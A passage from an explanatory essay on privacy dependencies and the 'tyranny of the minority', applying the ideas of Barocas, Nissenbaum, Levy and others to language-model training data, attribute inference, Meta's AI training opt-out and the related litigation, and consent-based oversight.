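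The smoking example also leaves out how anyone learned that Mr. S smokes and what they did with the information. Under contextual integrity, the information flows appropriately if he tells his doctor and the doctor recommends a scan, but not if an employer buys records of his cigarette purchases and turns him down for a job. The medical research is the same in both cases, so the objection successfully defends research but doesn't justify every use of the findings. The objection does show that it is an exaggeration to say the shop has unlocked "the same information" about its unregistered customers that the registrants gave it, since a 16.8% chance of being pregnant is much less informative than a due date.

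### Who wrongs whom

Barocas later worked out the wider problem with the sociologist Karen Levy. Barocas and Levy (2020), in *Privacy Dependencies*, distinguish three ways in which one person's privacy depends on what others reveal:

- **Ties:** an observer learns about someone through their family, friends or associates, as in the Facebook study.
- **Similarity:** an observer attributes a trait to someone because they resemble people known to have it, as Target did.
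- **Difference:** other people's disclosures make someone stand out, or make their silence look suspicious.

The tyranny of the minority is a dependency based on similarity. Dependencies based on difference are nearly the reverse, because they arise when most people disclose. If nearly all of a car insurer's customers let it track their driving, it may assume that the few who refuse are dangerous drivers, which makes refusing worse for them. According to the legal scholar Natalie Ram's Jotwell review, *Privacy Depends* (2022), Barocas and Levy think the best remedy here is to restrict mass data collection. Social pressure can sometimes keep people from exposing their friends, but it is unlikely to help strangers whose only similarity is that they like unscented lotion.

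Perhaps people have a duty not to disclose their own data if doing so affects others. The philosopher Carissa Véliz has argued that nobody has the moral authority to sell their own data, because it contains other people's data too. Munch and Mainz (2023), in *The privacy dependency thesis and self-defense*, object that if sharing your own data wrongs others in this way, those others might be entitled to harm you in self-defence, which seems absurd in many everyday cases.

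In *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, Munch and Mainz argue more directly that people who share facts about themselves do not usually violate anyone else's right to privacy. They say a right can impose a duty on people only if those people can find out what the duty requires. But what a listener can infer depends on what else the listener knows, which the speaker usually can't tell. They imagine Miles, who mentions his brother's odd behaviour to a friend and carefully avoids the subject of health. The friend has been reading medical journals and works out what is wrong with the brother. It would be unfair to say that Miles had violated his brother's rights by a mistake he could hardly have avoided.

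Munch and Mainz add that if speakers were responsible for everything others might infer from what they share, it would be hard to explain why they don't also give up their own privacy over those inferences. Someone who posts a holiday photo would then have permitted a viewer to diagnose skin cancer from it. Munch and Mainz reject both conclusions, holding that sharing a fact about yourself neither violates other people's privacy nor waives any right you may have against inferences.

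They allow a possible exception for genetic data. If Peter publishes his genetic risk of heart disease, he also reveals the risk of his identical twin, Carl. Since it is common knowledge that identical twins share their genes, Peter can't claim he didn't know he was revealing Carl's risk.

This exception is a problem for the argument under Barocas and Nissenbaum's assumption of perfect notice. If Target had told each registrant exactly how it would use her purchases to identify other pregnant women, she couldn't have pleaded ignorance either. Munch and Mainz acknowledge that very clear notices could change people's duties online, but think such notices are a remote prospect. They also accept that knowingly helping a company build an invasive model may be wrong, but as a contribution to the company's wrongdoing, not as a violation of privacy.

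A registrant can also defend herself without pleading ignorance, because her data changed the estimate for other customers by about 0.01 percentage points in the worked example, so staying off the registry would have protected nobody. Only a large group of registrants acting together could have stopped the shop, and the customers with the most to lose had no way to organise them.

Barocas and Nissenbaum write of "a choice forced on the majority by a minority", but the women on Target's registry chose only to make a list of presents. It was Target that used the list to find other pregnant women. "Tyranny" is therefore a poor description of what the minority does, though it does capture the position of those other women, who had no say. Munch and Mainz suggest that the duties may fall on companies that exploit privacy dependencies, and on society as a whole to regulate them.

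## Machine learning data and the limits the authors propose

Target had to run a special project to learn which purchases go with pregnancy. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, picks up many such patterns as a by-product of its training. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in text written by people, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The predictions improve if the model captures which phrases go with which places, ages and jobs.

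The tyranny of the minority applies to these models almost unchanged. Some people write online about where they live or what illness they have, and the model learns what else such people tend to write. Anyone can then apply the pattern to a person who never disclosed such facts, by giving the model something that person wrote. Target did not share its score, whereas millions of people can use the same language model. A model may also store pieces of the texts it learned from, so it can expose people in its training data as well as people outside it.

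### Three concerns about training data

Suppose Dana, the shopper with diabetes, has a Facebook account, and a company trains a model on public posts. This could go wrong in three different ways, which people often treat as the same problem.

The model might repeat something Dana posted. Researchers have extracted near-verbatim passages and personal contact details from several models. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, think this risk is overrated for the huge datasets used in initial training, where a model rarely memorizes text it has seen only a few times. They take it more seriously in fine-tuning, when a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, often going over it several times. Rare material may be especially exposed. *TRAP* (2026) reports experiments in which the rarer a kind of text was in the training mixture, the more of it the model memorized.

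Someone might also use the model to infer facts about Dana from what she writes. If she mentions finger pricks and counting carbohydrates, the model can predict that she has diabetes, even if none of her writing was in its training data.

Or the model might learn about Dana from other people. Her sister may have posted a photo of her captioned "Dana's first week on insulin".

An opt-out helps with only one of these concerns:

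| Concern | What changes if Dana opts out before training |
|---|---|
| The model repeats her posts | Her own posts stay out, though other people's copies may remain |
| Someone uses the model to infer facts from her writing | Almost nothing, because the model learned the patterns from many other people |
| The model learns about her from other people's posts | Nothing, unless those people opt out too |

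Computer scientists have paid most attention to the concern in the first row. Mireshghallah and Li used a language model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Of these, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 43.6% with protecting users' conversations. Only 5.8% dealt with inferring people's attributes, and 0.2% with gathering scattered public facts about a person. The training-data category also includes work on model theft and differentially private training, so the share on repetition alone is smaller.

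### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich set the pattern for research on what language models can infer about people in *Beyond Memorization* (2023). They collected comments by 520 Reddit users and had people label eight attributes, including age, income and location. They asked several models to guess the same attributes. One commenter complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly guessed Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

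GPT-4's first guess matched the label about 85% of the time. But the labels were other people's judgments, which the Reddit users had not confirmed, and the researchers counted only the labels that the labellers were fairly sure of. Because the 85% covers only people who had left usable clues, it isn't the chance that a model can guess a random user's income.

Later studies have kept much of this design. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines it formally. An attacker puts a person's text into a prompt that asks an existing, unaltered model for particular attributes. With N people and k attributes each, the attacker's accuracy is the number of correct guesses divided by N × k. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) tests a defence by giving a model such a prompt before and after anonymizing the text and comparing the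 results.

Chatbot users also reveal some information to the company that runs the model, even by asking a bare question, according to *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026). *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that fairly simple models, not only large ones, could infer sensitive attributes from Reddit comments. *Beyond PII* (2025) points out that researchers lack real-world datasets for testing, so it is harder to establish how well any of this works on ordinary people.

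These attacks fit the 2014 argument closely, since neither anonymizing the training data nor refusing to contribute to it would stop them. Dana can still withhold some clues by writing less, but that demands more of her than declining to tick a consent box.

### Meta's opt-out

In June 2024 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told European users that it planned to train AI on their content without asking for consent. The privacy organisation noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and the Irish regulator, which leads the EU's supervision of Meta, asked the company to wait. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead, using adults' public posts and comments and their interactions with its AI. Users could object by filling in a form. In *AI hot mess*, a critical account of the case, the law professor Pesch (2025) writes that Meta hid this option so well that media outlets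 published guides to finding it.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent order against Meta's training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, and Meta started four days later. The GDPR lets a company use personal data without consent for a legitimate interest, unless the interests of the people concerned override it. According to heise's *Urgent decision*, the court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data, that nobody could reliably anonymize all of it, and that no milder method would work as well. It gave weight to the fact that users had known about the plan since 2024 and could object. This was a preliminary review, as Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* notes, and the parties could still bring full proceedings.

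So Meta had neither full anonymization nor consent, and the court instead weighed the purpose of the training against the interests of the people affected. Barocas and Nissenbaum call for this kind of judgment, but Pesch argues that the court made it badly. The ruling doesn't mention Llama, the model Meta was training, or its intended uses, and she asks how anyone could assess the risks without knowing this. She also objects that the GDPR doesn't accept legitimate interest as grounds for using especially sensitive data, such as facts about health. The court held that the purpose of the stricter rules for such data did not require applying them here.

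Meta's opt-out did very little for people mentioned in other people's posts. Tobias Judin of Norway's data protection authority says in Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) that the form covers only what a user posts. Meta can still train on what other people post about that user unless those people object too. Judin considers it almost impossible to be sure of keeping one's data out of the training, even after deleting one's accounts. Pesch adds that people who never had an account can't object to such posts either, and that nobody can object to the use of personal data posted by institutions such as schools or sports clubs.

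If 10% of users object and five people have independently posted about Dana, the chance that all five have objected is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Even if half of all users objected, the chance would be about 3%.

Further challenges have not settled whether the training is lawful. In August 2025 a second German court dismissed an application to stop it, ruling that the matter wasn't urgent enough. The Irish regulator did not ban the training but told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked, according to a court document published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The safeguards included the right to object and measures to de-identify the data. On 1 November 2026, Digi.no reported that a complaint in Ireland was still pending.

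By then Meta had started another dispute by announcing, in October 2026, new terms for business accounts that would let it use content from websites connected to those accounts. According to Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, Meta responded to protests by postponing the change to 20 November, removing the word "train" and limiting the permission to advertising and business products. A Norwegian district court sided with several news organisations and barred Meta from making the change until a final ruling on whether it is lawful. News articles mention many people who have no say in a publisher's contract with Meta, so this dispute raises the same problem as the sister's post.

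### When a trained model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to a trained model itself if the model contains no personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took the view that language models contain none. According to Pesch's sources, the authority's head abandoned this view at the Cologne hearing and announced that he would try to stop Meta in Germany, then dropped that plan after the ruling.

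In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data by querying it, deliberately or not. The assessment must take into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

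This test deals with repetition. The test also helps Dana when a model has memorized her sister's caption, because the caption is personal data about Dana. But a model could pass the test and still guess from Dana's writing that she has diabetes. If an insurer fed her posts into the model, the GDPR would apply again to that use, even if it didn't apply to the model itself, because her posts and the resulting guess are both about an identifiable person.

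### Consent as a limited waiver

In *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, Barocas and Nissenbaum take their proposal for consent from *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, by the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill. Researchers running a clinical trial have many duties to a patient that the consent form doesn't have to list, such as not injuring, deceiving or robbing her. When she signs, she waives a few specific protections for a limited time and purpose. Agreeing to take one untested drug doesn't mean agreeing to take others.

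The form therefore needs to describe only what departs from her reasonable expectations. This can avoid the transparency paradox, but only if people can rely on the background duties. Barocas and Nissenbaum complain that privacy policy has neglected these duties while perfecting the forms.

Researchers may request a waiver only if people can be presumed to have their own reasons for granting it, or if the research promises significant benefits to others. The request must also be consistent with doing good, avoiding harm and treating people justly. In *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, Barocas and Nissenbaum stress that researchers with an unusual or risky study must convince expert peers and an ethics board that its likely value justifies the risks before they ask anyone to consent.

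Barocas and Nissenbaum don't apply this to a training dataset, but one can see how it might go. Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on posts from a public forum for people with diabetes:

1. The company establishes what members expect. They write for other patients, to give and receive advice.
2. It identifies the departures from those expectations. The posts would train a model that strangers can query. The model might repeat a post, and it might become better at recognizing diabetes from ordinary writing.
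3. It justifies these departures to an independent board. A chatbot that helps patients manage their illness serves the forum's purpose. A tool that helps insurers spot applicants with diabetes works against it, so the board would reject it even if every member were willing to sign.
4. The board sets duties that no signature can remove. It might require the company to delete details about members' relatives, test the model for memorized posts, and forbid customers to use it to estimate anyone's health.
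5. The company asks members to waive their expectations for this model and this purpose. If it later wants to use the posts for something else, it has to start again.

The third and fourth steps protect people who will never see the form, including members' relatives and people with diabetes who have never visited the forum. An opt-out corresponds only to the fifth step, and only weakly, because it treats silence as agreement. The Irish regulator did give Meta's plan some review beforehand and obtained changes to it. But it announced the outcome in a one-page press release that, Pesch writes, cited no provision of the GDPR.

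The medical model would need one important change, because US federal rules tell ethics boards not to count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks of the research. These boards protect participants, whereas the tyranny of the minority affects people outside the study. A board that copied the medical rules could approve the insurers' tool after checking only that it was safe for the forum's members.

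### Who sets the standards

Barocas and Nissenbaum do not say who should set these standards. Medicine has licensed professions, ethics boards and a fairly settled purpose. But people use a general-purpose chatbot as a tutor, a clerk and a confidant, so its developer could appeal to the purposes of whichever context suited the developer best. Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, ask why those who build and use inferential systems should alone decide which inferences are legitimate, but they don't name another authority. They point to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which specifies who may receive medical information and what they may do with it. HIPAA shows that lawmakers can write such rules for one sector, but it offers no guidance on a product used across all sectors.

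Another objection is that relying on norms can legitimize bad practices. Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025), in *What's Privacy Good for?*, argue that once posting photos online has become normal, contextual integrity can't identify a violation, even after new software lets people turn the photos into fake pornography. This is unfair to the theory, because passing a holiday photo to someone who makes pornography from it is a different information flow from showing it to friends, and even an established norm has to serve the purposes of its context. The objection is stronger when norms change slowly. If training on public posts becomes routine, people may come to expect it, and fewer will ask whether it was justified.

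Gajavalli and colleagues also argue that contextual integrity covers only meaningful facts, such as someone's age, and leaves out what a system infers from other data. Engelmann and Nissenbaum concede that a series of appropriate flows can still lead to an inappropriate inference, but reply that regulators can restrict who receives data and under what conditions, as well as the type of data. A rule could let Dana's supermarket use her purchases to restock its shelves but not to estimate her health, even if each purchase looks harmless.

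Gajavalli and colleagues would instead define privacy as protection from harm, whether the harm comes from facts a company collected or facts it inferred. They surveyed 400 students about 14 possible harms from AI in education and hiring. Surveys like this could let the people affected set the standards, but the students' views varied with their age, sex and race, so someone would still have to decide between them.

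### How much AI can infer

All of this matters less if the inferences are poor. Engelmann and Nissenbaum attack the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", a belief that leads some scholars to give up on special protection for sensitive data. They argue that many impressive results come from "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complex idea to fit whatever data they can easily get. In one well-known study, researchers paid online workers to complete a depression questionnaire, then trained a model to link the results to the colours in the workers' Instagram photos. The model learned only to predict a questionnaire score, which a clinician would treat as one piece of evidence among several when diagnosing depression.

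Errors can also build up when one guess rests on another. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a study in which researchers used a phone's motion sensor to infer how its owner was moving, then inferred the owner's emotions from the movement. Their criticism applies much less to Staab's test, because whether someone lives in Melbourne has a definite answer.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which Barocas later wrote with Angelina Wang and colleagues, criticizes systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about them on that basis, such as tools that predict who will reoffend or which students will drop out. It identifies seven recurring problems. One is that nobody can predict such outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning, partly because lives depend on events that haven't happened yet. Another is that the people a system is used on often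 differ from those whose data trained it.

These later works give another reason to think that withholding consent may make a difference, since a poor prediction doesn't reveal a person's secret. But they don't weaken the case for judging the practice itself, because a company can act on a bad prediction as easily as on a good one. Barocas and Nissenbaum allowed for this in 2014, when they wrote that the threat came from organisations becoming "sufficiently confident to act on these uncertain inferences". An insurer that wrongly decides Dana's neighbour has diabetes hasn't discovered anything about him, but he still pays a higher premium. Anonymizing the training set or getting a signed consent form wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a board that asked for evidence of accuracy might find it.
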